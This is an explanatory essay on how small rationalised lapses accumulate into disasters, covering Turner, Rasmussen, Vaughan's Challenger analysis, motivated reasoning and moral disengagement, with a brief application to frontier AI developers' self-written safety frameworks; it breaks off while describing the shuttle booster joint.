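# How small excuses build up to disasters, and whether AI developers are making them

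## What it means to say that excuses build up to a disaster

Investigators of explosions, shipwrecks and spacecraft losses often find a run of small decisions behind them rather than a single reckless one. Over months or years, people let warnings or broken safety rules pass, and had a reason each time. The sociologist Barry Turner called the time before a disaster, when warning signs collect and people miss or misread them, its incubation period. Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and coined "normalisation of deviance" to describe how a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal and acceptable. Researchers have since looked for the pattern in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the organisations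 building advanced AI are vulnerable to it too.

In a small, invented example, a chemical plant has a storage tank with a high-level alarm, and the plant's rules forbid filling the tank while the alarm is out of order. One Monday the alarm fails its test. A new sensor will take a week to arrive and stopping would mean missing a delivery, so the shift manager keeps the tank in use and sends an operator to read the gauge every hour. The week passes without incident, but the sensor does not arrive. The manager carries on for another week after a shorter discussion, because nothing went wrong in the first. By the fifth week the operator has other work and reads the gauge every two or three hours. In the sixth week the gauge sticks and the tank overflows.

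The claim that excuses build up to a disaster has four steps, and the plant goes through all of them:

1. A standard exists: no filling without a working alarm.
2. Something breaches it: the alarm fails and the filling goes on.
3. Somebody finds a reason for going on: the operator can read the gauge.
4. That reason becomes a precedent, and going on the next time takes less argument.

Without the precedent, the lapses would be separate and would not build up. In the first week the manager compares the plant with the written rule, but by the third he compares it with how it was the week before. The U.S. Army's safety guidance *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* describes the same change, in which supervisors leave a deviation alone and people take it as acceptable and keep deviating.

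Quiet weeks make a poor precedent because they are likely even when the risk is serious. Suppose that without its alarm the tank has a 1 per cent chance of overflowing in any week. The chance of five quiet weeks in a row is then about 95 per cent. If the weekly risk is five times as high, the chance of five quiet weeks is still about 77 per cent. The manager can hardly tell from experience which of the two plants he is running, yet over half a year the tank in the safer plant has about a 23 per cent chance of overflowing, and the tank in the other has about a 74 per cent chance. A quiet month does count against the very worst possibilities, so Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. But the evidence is weak, and people rely on it heavily.

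A precedent can also grow out of an unavoidable breach. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of the psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, gives the example of British railway shunters. The rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together, a position in which shunters died every year. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed, so shunters had to stand there to do the job. Reason observes that people who break a rule out of necessity often discover that the forbidden way is also easier, and it becomes a habit.

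The shunters' rule also shows that a standard can be bad. Reason reports that nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to bad procedures, which were wrong, out of date, impossible to find or unworkable in the situation. Breaking a rule therefore does not by itself prove danger, and much depends on the reason people give for breaking it.

### Excuses, errors, exceptions and calculations

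A rationalisation is a reason that someone adopts to make a choice look acceptable once they have made or come to favour it, not the reason that led them to it. An excuse, in the narrow sense that matters for disasters, is a rationalisation that lets people carry on as before despite a warning or a breach of a standard.

Psychologists disagree about how broadly to define rationalisation. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines it as making up, after an act, the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. This reverses rational action, in which a person works out what to do from the beliefs and desires they already have. A published reply, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), denies that rationalisation typically comes after the act. A wider definition that includes reasoning before the act is more useful for studying disasters, because it covers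 the plant manager. The delivery date made him want to keep the tank in use, and he then thought of the gauge before he acted.

Honest error is different because the person does not know they are departing from the standard. James Reason separates errors from violations, in which people break a rule deliberately but do not intend the harm. Both occurred at Chernobyl in 1986. An operator mistakenly undershot the power level required for a planned test. The operators then deliberately switched off one safety system after another to finish the test. Even here the two categories overlap, because the operators seem not to have understood the physics of their reactor. Their deliberate breach therefore rested on an honest mistake about the danger. Reason calls this mixture a "misvention", short for "mistaken circumvention".

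In a justified exception, someone knowingly breaks a rule for a sound reason. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to gather in the galley area, near the top of the accommodation. A fireball later struck that area, and most of those who had obeyed died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat by rope and ladder. Reason calls their breach a "correct violation".

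The fireball made that judgement easy. Reason remarks that in military history, usually only the outcome of a battle decides whether a general was right to break the rules, but a manager with a broken alarm doesn't yet know the outcome. He can instead ask whether he would change his decision if the reason for it turned out to be false. He would if it were a good reason, whereas he would replace an excuse with another and carry on. In the first week, the gauge readings may have been a good reason to keep filling. They guard against the same danger as the alarm, and perhaps the manager would have stopped if no operator had been free to take them. By the fifth week the readings had become less frequent and the filling continued, so the readings no longer justified it.

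The rival explanation for the whole pattern is amoral calculation, in which decision-makers see the danger and accept it because they expect to gain. Vaughan (1998) sets out this view in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* to dispute it. Her examples include the Ford Pinto. According to documents that later surfaced, the car's makers estimated in figures the lives that would be lost without a redesign and weighed them against its cost. Production continued even though people had already died. She also cites executives in the American electrical equipment industry who admitted knowing at the time that their price-fixing was illegal and harmful.

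So amoral calculation does happen, but it is less clear how much misconduct it explains. Vaughan cites the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who studied 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found that people had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages in only two. Seventeen public-sector cases cannot show how common such calculation is in private companies under commercial pressure. The distinction still matters for deterrence. A heavier fine may deter a manager who is calculating, but Vaughan argues that punishment is less effective where people have come to see the deviation as normal, because they do not think they are doing anything that deserves it.

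### Why the claim needs no liars

People who rationalise usually believe what they say. Cushman reviews many experiments on this. In one, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen a destination came to like it more, although they had not chosen anything. Other studies found that people rate a horse as more likely to win once they have bet on it.

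*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested for the effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people argue for what they already think. The debaters became more likely to believe facts that favoured their side, and more confident that its position was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side. It also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which suggests that the debaters were not just pretending to believe their side. A manager whose job is to defend a delivery date is in a similar position, but has no random assignment to remind him that he could have been arguing the opposite.

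Cushman thinks this tendency can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms often contain sound information that a person never reasoned out, and adopting the beliefs that would make sense of them can improve later thinking. An experienced crew's routine, for example, may be safer than the manual. The argument is weakest for rare events, because a routine that formed over five weeks without an overflow contains very little information about overflows.

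### When an excuse is a cause

Excuses help cause a disaster only if the activity would have stopped or changed without them. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, money or rivals to keep working when safety calls for delay. It could be strong enough to keep the tank in use whatever anyone says about the gauges, in which case the excuse would not explain the decision.

A rationalisation is by definition not the reason that led to a choice, but taking it away can still change the choice, because wanting to do something and feeling free to do it are separate matters. The delivery date makes the manager want to break the rule. The rule itself, the colleagues who know it and the manager's own respect for it stand in the way, and the excuse removes these obstacles. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, made this argument about young offenders. They noticed that delinquents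 often felt guilt and admired honest people, and proposed that they still accepted society's rules but found ways to treat their own case as an exception, for instance by telling themselves that nobody really got hurt. They wrote that such justifications can come before the act and make it possible. Their evidence was mostly clinical impressions, which they admitted called for caution.

Experiments can test the point more directly by taking the excuse away. In *Justified ethicality*, Handgraaf, Shalvi and colleagues asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Some could roll three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. Their reports looked as if they were giving the highest of the three. People who could roll only once lied less. The roll was private in both versions, so a difference in the risk of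 getting caught probably doesn't explain the result. Seeing a six, even on a roll that did not count, seems to have made it easier to report one.

Not knowing can serve as an excuse too. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions from experiments in which people could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. It found that 40 per cent avoided the information, though it was easy to get, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. Some of those people may just not have cared enough to look, so the excuse probably explains only part of the fall.

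These results make it plausible that an available excuse changes conduct, although they come from people deciding about modest sums of money, with no risk of an accident such as a tank overflowing. They also suggest that the test has to compare the manager's conduct with what the manager would do without any acceptable excuse, because removing one excuse proves little if others remain.

We also need to check whether carrying on led to the disaster. Reason describes the causes of such accidents as "singly insufficient but necessary". At the plant, the alarm was missing and the gauge was stuck, and there would have been no harm if either had worked. Calling the excuse a cause means that it was one of several, not that it was enough by itself.

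How long such a series can run depends on luck. If the operator had found the liquid just below the brim in the fourth week, that would have been a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but was not, wholly or partly by luck. Reason describes near misses as "free lessons", but a manager can also take one as proof that the hourly readings work. Production pressure may also reverse the burden of proof. In the first week the manager has to show that running without the alarm is safe, but by the fifth a worried technician would have to show that it is dangerous.

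The same questions apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their closest equivalent to the plant's rule is the safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. Barkett and colleagues stress that the companies write, apply and enforce these policies themselves. A developer can therefore change the rule, which the shift manager could not do, and then it has no breach to excuse. Whether a change is an excuse or an improvement depends on the reasons for it, and the question about the gauge applies to those reasons too.

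### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Accident inquiries are good at establishing that a standard existed and that people kept breaching it. But they start from a known outcome, so hindsight bias can make the event seem more foreseeable, and the old warnings clearer, than they were at the time. Participants' later accounts of their motives are weaker evidence, and Vaughan complains that research on decisions to break rules has had to rely on them. Records from before the event help. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts that Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" behind the launch until documents in the National Archives changed her mind. Experiments can remove an excuse and measure the difference, though the stakes are low. Reviews across industries give some evidence of how common the pattern is. Case studies can't show this,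 as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge about their own three, which they chose because the records were so full. For AI developers, the main material is the companies' own frameworks, revisions and incident reports, along with some outside investigations. Cases where someone stopped in time to prevent an accident are the hardest to find, because they don't lead to inquiries.

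## Theories of how organisations and people come to accept a danger

Researchers have explained the acceptance of danger in two ways. Sociologists and safety engineers study how organisations handle information and how everyday work changes under pressure, while psychologists and criminologists study what people tell themselves when they want to do something that a rule or their conscience forbids. The explanations differ on whether people judge a danger honestly but by poor rules, or bend their judgement towards the answer they want. Both can be true of the same workplace, such as a chemical plant.

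### Warnings that nobody puts together

Barry Turner developed his theory from the reports of official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an 11-year period. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he divided the course of a disaster into six stages:

1. People share beliefs about the hazards around them and have laws, codes and customs that fit those beliefs.
2. During the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs build up, and people overlook or misread them.
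3. A precipitating event, such as a fire or a collision, makes people see the earlier events differently.
4. The precautions collapse and the harm begins.
5. People improvise to rescue the victims and limit the damage.
6. An inquiry reports, and people change their beliefs and precautions to match what they have learned.

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976), published two years before the book, compares the public inquiries into three disasters. In all three, organisations had held rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders and attended to what Turner called decoys. A decoy is a real hazard that people deal with properly while a worse one goes unattended. One of the disasters happened at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, when an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer and eleven people died. The transporter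 was moving very slowly over a level crossing whose automatic barriers gave about 24 seconds' warning of a train. A notice told drivers of very large or slow vehicles to telephone the signalman first, but nobody in the convoy did. The crew were watching whether the load would clear the overhead electric wires, which were the decoy.

Turner wanted to know what stops people from using warnings they could have had. *Disaster Incubation*, Ansell's overview of the classic theories, relays a summary of Turner's answer that lists five obstacles. The information may be completely unknown. Someone may note it without understanding what it means. Several people may each have part of it, but nobody puts the parts together. Bad news may not reach senior managers. Finally, the information may not fit the categories people already use, so they don't know what to do with it.

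Only some of these cases involve excuses. A manager who has never heard of a fault has nothing to excuse, and neither do two departments that each hold half of a warning. People can make excuses only once they have noticed a warning and have to decide what it means or whether to pass it on. Turner allowed for this, describing people who played down a danger because they feared the worst, and out-of-date safety rules that everyone routinely broke. But his theory is mainly about failures of knowledge, and it implies that a long run of missed warnings doesn't prove that anyone explained them away.

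### Why work moves towards the edge

Turner explains why warnings go unused, but says less about why the work often becomes more dangerous in the meantime. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism for this in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically beyond the first, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

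People constantly try small variations in how they work, because conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random variations alone would not move working practice in any consistent direction, but managers favour those that save money and workers favour those that save effort. Both preferences lead away from the first two boundaries, so practice tends to migrate towards the third.

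The boundaries also differ in how easily people can see them. An overspent budget shows up in the accounts, and an exhausting shift is obvious the same evening, but people often get no sign that they have reached the edge of safe operation. Rasmussen attributes this partly to good design. A hazardous plant has several defences, so when one fails, the others still prevent an accident, and someone who lets one lapse sees no effect.

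In Rasmussen's terms, where the boundary lies for one person depends on which defences other people have already given up. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each out of action on one day in a hundred, and an accident happens only when all three are out together. That would happen on about one day in a million, or once in 2,700 years. If one team stops maintaining its defence to save money, the average wait for an accident falls to about 27 years, and the team will probably see nothing go wrong. If a second team in another department then makes the same saving, the average wait falls to 100 days. The second team has done nothing worse than the first, and may not know what the first has done.

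Rasmussen illustrates this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate parts of the system had made choices about passenger numbers, truck loads, berths and timetables, each trying to run their own part cheaply. Together, these choices left the ship with poor stability and a hurried departure. He thinks that when an accident has been prepared in this way, removing one trigger would probably only delay it until another set it off.

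In Rasmussen's model, excuses matter less than they seem to after an accident, because workers who find a quicker method may never feel they have broken a rule. He also points out that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working exactly to rule. Investigators can therefore nearly always find a broken rule and somebody to blame. We can learn little from that unless we know how often people broke the same rule without an accident.

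Rasmussen supports the model with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. All four cases ended in catastrophe, so we can't use them to estimate how often practice moves towards the edge and stops. The model also has no units. It explains why a plant manager should expect pressure towards the edge, but he could not use it to work out how close he is. Rasmussen does allow for pressure the other way, for example from safety campaigns, but he expects it to work only for as long as someone keeps it up.

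### The limit that moves with each approval

People in Rasmussen's model can drift without noticing. Diane Vaughan found something more surprising at NASA, where engineers formally examined the warnings, recorded their reasoning and drifted anyway. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts how she reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the space shuttle's booster rockets and found the same five steps repeated launch after launch:

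1. A signal of possible danger appears, such as damage that the design did not predict.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger on the record.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials record the damage as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

If the flight returns safely, the damage accepted in the fourth step becomes the standard for the next review. Vaughan (1997) applies her findings to the U.S. Forest Service in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*. She calls a problem "normalized" when people first see it as a signal of danger and then, after considering it, reinterpret it as acceptable. She thinks the first acceptance matters most. The engineers had expected no damage to the rubber seals in the booster joints, but once they had accepted some, they were discussing how much was tolerable.

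The way the warnings arrived made the danger easier to accept. Vaughan describes some signals as mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by several without, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from a freak event that would not recur. When damage became frequent, the signals became routine. The engineers had predicted a certain amount of wear, so seeing it again reassured them that they understood the joint. Predicting damage correctly is some evidence of understanding, but people can predict how fast something wears without knowing how much wear will break it.

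The arithmetic of a moving standard explains how careful people can end up a long way from where they started. Suppose that a plant's original limit for some kind of wear is 1 millimetre, and that reviewers will approve up to 10 per cent more than the last case they accepted. If every request uses the full allowance, the limit after *n* approvals is

1 mm × 1.1ⁿ

If the limit for a part starts at 1 millimetre and each approval raises it by 10 per cent, it reaches 1.1 millimetres after one approval, 1.21 after two and about 2.59 after ten. Suppose the part fails at 2 millimetres. The seventh approval allows 1.95 and the eighth allows 2.14, which is past the point of failure, but to the reviewers the eighth request looks just like the other seven. If they had measured each request against the original limit, with the same 10 per cent tolerance, they would never have allowed more than 1.1 millimetres.

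Moving a limit can be reasonable. The original figure may have been a cautious guess, and engineers who learn that a part tolerates more wear should be able to use that knowledge. But each approval should rest on new evidence about the breaking point, such as a laboratory test that wears the part until it fails. Another safe flight with 1.5 millimetres of wear mainly shows that the part could survive that much wear that day, and is little evidence of whether it would survive 1.65 millimetres.

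Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, calls the long-run result "drift into failure", and one of his main examples closely resembles the calculation. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after the screw mechanism that moved its horizontal tail failed for lack of grease. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the mechanism about every 300 flight hours. By 1996 the airline's interval had reached about 2,550 hours, more than eight times as long. The airline had lengthened it through a series of changes to the maintenance schedule, each time extending an interval that had seemed to work.

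According to Ansell, Dekker finds the earlier theories of Turner and James Reason too "Newtonian", meaning that they look for a faulty component, as if an organisation were a machine. Dekker instead sees an organisation as an open system that keeps adjusting to competing demands, so it can drift away from safety while every component works as intended. Scott Snook described a similar drift in his study of two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over northern Iraq in 1994. Separate groups had each settled into practices that worked well locally but conflicted with the standards meant to coordinate them.

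Dekker's account explains well why nobody notices the trend. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against it, because almost any organisation's history contains adjustments that look like drift once we know it ended badly. The greasing intervals are persuasive because investigators could compare them with the manufacturer's recommendation, whereas many claims of drift have no such standard to compare against.

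### Why more reviews may not help

NASA had people outside the group whose job was to look at the whole series of changes, which should make a moving limit easy to catch, but they did not stop the limit from moving. Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy, which *System Effects* defines as the way an organisation's structure and people's dependence on others for information make it hard for those responsible for oversight to see how serious a problem is.

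This differs from a cover-up because everyone at NASA knew about the damage. But the doubts about it were lost as information moved up through the four levels of review before each launch. Vaughan describes day-long arguments over thick packages of engineering charts at the lowest level. By the top level, these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. Senior officials had no analysis of their own to check the conclusion against, so they approved it, which gave it more authority.

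Suppose a reviewer misses a flaw 30 per cent of the time. If four reviewers examine the evidence independently, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1 per cent. If the last three rely on the first reviewer's analysis, the chance is still 30 per cent, even though the document has four signatures. The people signing it may sincerely feel that four checks are safer than one.

NASA's safety staff had the same difficulty. Vaughan reports that they got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was more independent, but it visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. According to Vaughan, the presidential commission that investigated Challenger had a similar problem. It had three months, so it delegated most interviews to hired investigators and searched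 the archive by keyword, which meant that memos were read out of context.

Structural secrecy is one of three parts of Vaughan's theory. Another is the "production of culture", in which repeated review and acceptance created a shared belief that the risk was tolerable. The third is the "culture of production", in which political and budget pressures made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem like ordinary engineering. Critics sometimes overlook this combination. Pomeroy (2025), for example, objects to analyses of Challenger that focus on single causes "like 'normalization of deviance'", and instead maps decisions at several levels of NASA and its contractors. That objection is fair to people who use the phrase as a complete diagnosis, but less fair to Vaughan, who wrote that none of her three factors was sufficient alone.

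### How people talk themselves into it

The psychologist Ziva Kunda studied how people reason when they want a particular answer, which these accounts do not require. Her paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes wanting to be accurate from wanting to reach a specific conclusion. People who want to be accurate tend to think longer and more carefully. Those who want a specific conclusion also think, but their wish affects which memories they search, which facts they consider relevant and which standards they apply.

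Kunda argued that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would convince an impartial observer, and that they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Because they have done some real reasoning, they feel objective. In one of her earlier experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men.

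The manager with the broken tank alarm could go through the same process without telling himself anything false, because a selection of true facts can still give a false picture. He remembers the weeks when the gauge readings were right. He asks the operator who has read gauges for 20 years, and doesn't think to ask the technician who knows how often gauges stick. He accepts a reading at once if it looks normal, but has it taken again if it looks high.

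Kunda's limit on self-persuasion also suggests that people are more likely to talk themselves into accepting a danger when the evidence is ambiguous. The manager could not make a respectable case for filling the tank if it were visibly running over, but he could if the signals were mixed or weak, like those Vaughan describes.

Motivated reasoning affects whether people believe something is dangerous. People may also need a way to avoid feeling that they are doing wrong. In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that young offenders exempt themselves from rules they still accept, using five "techniques of neutralization". The offenders used them to excuse theft and vandalism, but each has an equivalent at the plant.

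| Technique | What the manager might say |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Head office fixed the delivery date and wouldn't pay for a spare sensor." |
| Denial of injury | "We've run it this way for a month and haven't spilled a drop." |
| Denial of the victim | "The contractors know not to park by the tank. If they get splashed, that's their lookout." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The inspectors have never run a night shift in their lives." |
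| Appeal to higher loyalties | "If we lose this customer, half the crew lose their jobs." |

Only the denial of injury is about how dangerous the tank is. The other four statements could be true and the tank would be just as likely to overflow. Head office may really have been stingy about the sensor, for instance. Some of them could still be part of a good argument. Saving jobs might justify a small risk, but the manager has to say how big the risk is, and the appeal to loyalty tends to end the discussion before anyone asks.

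Albert Bandura, another psychologist, developed a broader theory that he called moral disengagement. He argued that people mostly refrain from harmful acts because they would condemn themselves afterwards, and that eight mechanisms can switch off this self-condemnation. Three of them change how the act looks. People can give it a moral purpose ("the hospital needs this chemical"), rename it ("we're on manual level control") or compare it with something worse ("the site across the river has two alarms out"). With two others, people make their own part look smaller by passing responsibility to a superior or spreading it over a group ("the whole shift meeting agreed"). The sixth is to ignore or play down the consequences. The seventh is to blame the victims for their injuries, and the eighth is to stop seeing them as people, which in safety work could mean treating the contractors by the tank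 only as numbers in a risk table.

Spreading responsibility connects Bandura's theory with structural secrecy. In a four-level review, the engineer can say that others will check the work and the director can say that others already have, so neither has to decide for themselves that the plant is safe.

Bandura wrote mostly about cruelty and Sykes and Matza about crime, and in both cases people had some sense that the act was wrong. Their theories should therefore explain the first breaches better than later ones that have become routine, because a person who sees nothing wrong has no guilt to relieve. That would fit Vaughan's view that the first acceptance is the critical one, although she reached it without assuming that anybody felt guilty.

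### How an excuse becomes common property

*The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), by Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand, explains how an excuse can survive in an organisation after the person who first made it leaves. It describes three processes that support each other. In institutionalisation, an act that someone once had to decide on becomes routine, so people repeat it without making a decision. In rationalisation, the group develops shared explanations of why the act is acceptable. In socialisation, newcomers learn the act and the explanations together.

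The plant manager agonised a little in the first week. A new operator who starts in the fifth week finds a clipboard for gauge readings by the tank. When she asks about the alarm, a colleague tells her that this site reads levels by hand and always has. She never has to choose between the rule and the delivery, because the manager made that choice before she arrived. She has no personal stake in the original decision, and her acceptance makes the practice look more normal to the people who taught her.

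Ashforth and Anand think that newcomers usually take on a corrupt practice in small steps. The group first gives them something minor to do, along with an explanation that makes it seem reasonable. Once they have done it, they have a motive to believe the explanation. Some groups also keep a kind of moral account, in which good work earns the right to a lapse ("after the safety record we've had, we're entitled to one late repair"). This resembles treating weeks without an accident as evidence of safety, but here the group uses its good record as credit, which doesn't show that the next lapse is safe.

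The theory was developed to explain corruption, where the participants gain and other people are usually harmed. In an industrial accident, the people who accept a risk may be exposed to it themselves. That ought to make them more careful, and sometimes does, so the theory may not fully apply to accidents. The part about newcomers applies best, because it depends on ordinary learning and doesn't require anyone to profit.

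Shared explanations can also be valuable. Fiery Cushman calls turning habits and norms into explicit beliefs "representational exchange", and a group benefits because its members can teach these beliefs to newcomers. An experienced worker who invents a reason for tapping a gauge before reading it may pass on a good habit even if the reason is wrong. But if Rasmussen is right, cost and effort shape working habits every day, while danger rarely corrects them, so the beliefs newcomers learn may reflect what is convenient more than what is safe.

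### Accidents without excuses

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them, because they combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another too quickly for people to stop and think. Either property alone is manageable. A university is complex, for example, but its staff usually have time to correct a mistake.

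Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They misunderstood what was happening rather than knowingly ignoring a warning. He also doubted that more safety equipment would solve the problem, since each new device adds connections that can fail in unexpected ways.

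Barkett and colleagues read the same accident as a case of normalised deviance too. They argue that staff had handled minor faults for years with improvised workarounds, which became standard practice and left the operators unprepared. They call their reading complementary to Perrow's, and it may well be. However, a misleading light could also have fooled a crew with no bad habits, so the workarounds explain how bad the accident became better than they explain why it happened.

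Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He later excluded Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal, which he attributed to more ordinary failures of equipment and management. But the theory still implies that refusing excuses cannot prevent every disaster. In a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling, an organisation could have a catastrophe without ever relaxing its safety limits.

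Researchers around the University of California, Berkeley, came to a more hopeful view by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others began this work in the 1980s, and studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant, among others. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified several habits these organisations shared. Staff treat small failures as possible symptoms of something larger, resist simple explanations and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank.

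In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day the seaman was commended at a formal ceremony for reporting his own mistake. In Vaughan's cycle, an official would have reviewed the missing tool and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The carrier instead kept to its original standard despite the considerable disruption, and the ceremony showed the crew that doing so was valued.

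It is hard to know how much of the good record these habits explain. The researchers chose organisations that had avoided disaster, and an organisation can do that for a long time by luck. Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the American nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found that it had had a series of alarming close calls, and that the organisations involved had an interest in describing them as successes. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers can also pause work for an afternoon without going bankrupt, so they face less of the economic pressure Rasmussen described than most companies do. The research makes it credible that organisations can avoid drift, at least for a while and where somebody is willing to pay for delay.

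### Did the engineers follow their rules or their wishes?

Vaughan's and Kunda's theories explain the behaviour of the Challenger engineers differently. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the enlarged edition of her 1996 book, describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment", but attributes it to a mistake people made while properly following the rules of their organisation and profession. Kunda's theory would lead us to suspect that people who wanted to launch convinced themselves it was safe through reasoning that seemed honest.

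Vaughan has good evidence against a crude version of that suspicion. The engineers who protested on the eve of the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that recommended flying. Vaughan first wondered whether managers had bullied them into it, but she found that the two groups agreed. One manager told her that they all thought alike because they had all trained as engineers. The same booster engineers had previously initiated a two-month launch delay, which they would not have done if they had simply reasoned their way to whatever the schedule required.

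But if, as Kunda argues, people accept a conclusion only when they can justify it to an impartial observer, then engineers who wanted to launch would justify launching by the accepted methods of engineering. They would follow every rule, believe what they wrote, and stop if the evidence against launching was strong enough. Both theories therefore predict the records Vaughan found. Documents from the time can show which arguments people used, but not which ones they would have used if they had wanted the opposite result.

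The rules themselves may also have been biased towards launching. Vaughan explains that NASA's culture demanded quantitative evidence in launch decisions and gave no weight to hunches. Once engineers had figures showing that the boosters were safe to fly, they could not interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why the joint behaved as it did. So an engineer with a vague worry needed numbers, but the tests that might have produced them required a delay. If so, production pressure would have had its effect when the organisation decided what counted as proof, and people could then apply the rules honestly and still lean towards flying.

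Perrow objected more bluntly that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really a matter of power. Some of her own evidence supports him. Vaughan quotes an engineer who told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". She counts this as conformity to hierarchy, one of the beliefs engineers absorb in training. But he could equally have made up his own mind and known that he would be overruled.

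The participants' agreement with Vaughan doesn't settle whether she was right. When she sent them her manuscript, nearly all accepted her interpretation, but it also cleared them of misconduct, so they had reason to welcome it. The exception was Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, who complained, "You make us sound like puppets."

The disagreement affects whether "excuse" is the right word. If Vaughan is right, "acceptable risk" was the reason the engineers acted on, and though it was a bad reason, it was not a rationalisation. If motivated reasoning shaped their analysis, it was partly an excuse, even though they believed it. One way to find out would be to give the same data to equally qualified engineers who stood to gain nothing from a launch. Under Vaughan's theory, they would have accepted the risk too if they had the same training and rules of proof,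 whereas under Kunda's, more of them would have asked for the tests. NASA had no such group, because its safety staff depended on the agency for money and its outside panel depended on the project engineers to say which problems were serious.

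## The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a failed joint in one of the two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known since 1977 that the joint did not behave as its designers intended. They reviewed the problem many times and usually wrote down why they thought they could keep flying, so we can compare their reasons from one flight to the next and see what they did when a reason failed.

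### How the joint was supposed to work

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. The rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped channel on the next, and two rubber O-rings ran around the booster inside the joint to seal the gap. Each ring was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Putty filled the space in front of the rings to keep hot gas off them. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the putty outwards, and the air trapped behind it would force the first ring, called the primary, tightly into the gap. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring behind it would seal in the same way. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

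Thiokol had adapted the joint design from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. But in the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring cases fitted tightly together and kept most of the gas away from the O-ring. The shuttle's O-rings had to hold back the full pressure with only putty in front of them. In 1982, Thiokol still cited the Titan's record as a reason to trust the shuttle joint.

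In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would push the metal parts of the joint together, but the parts bent away from each other and opened the gap by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). This "joint rotation" loosened the grip on both rings. The engineers doubted that it would cause serious trouble and planned no further tests of it.

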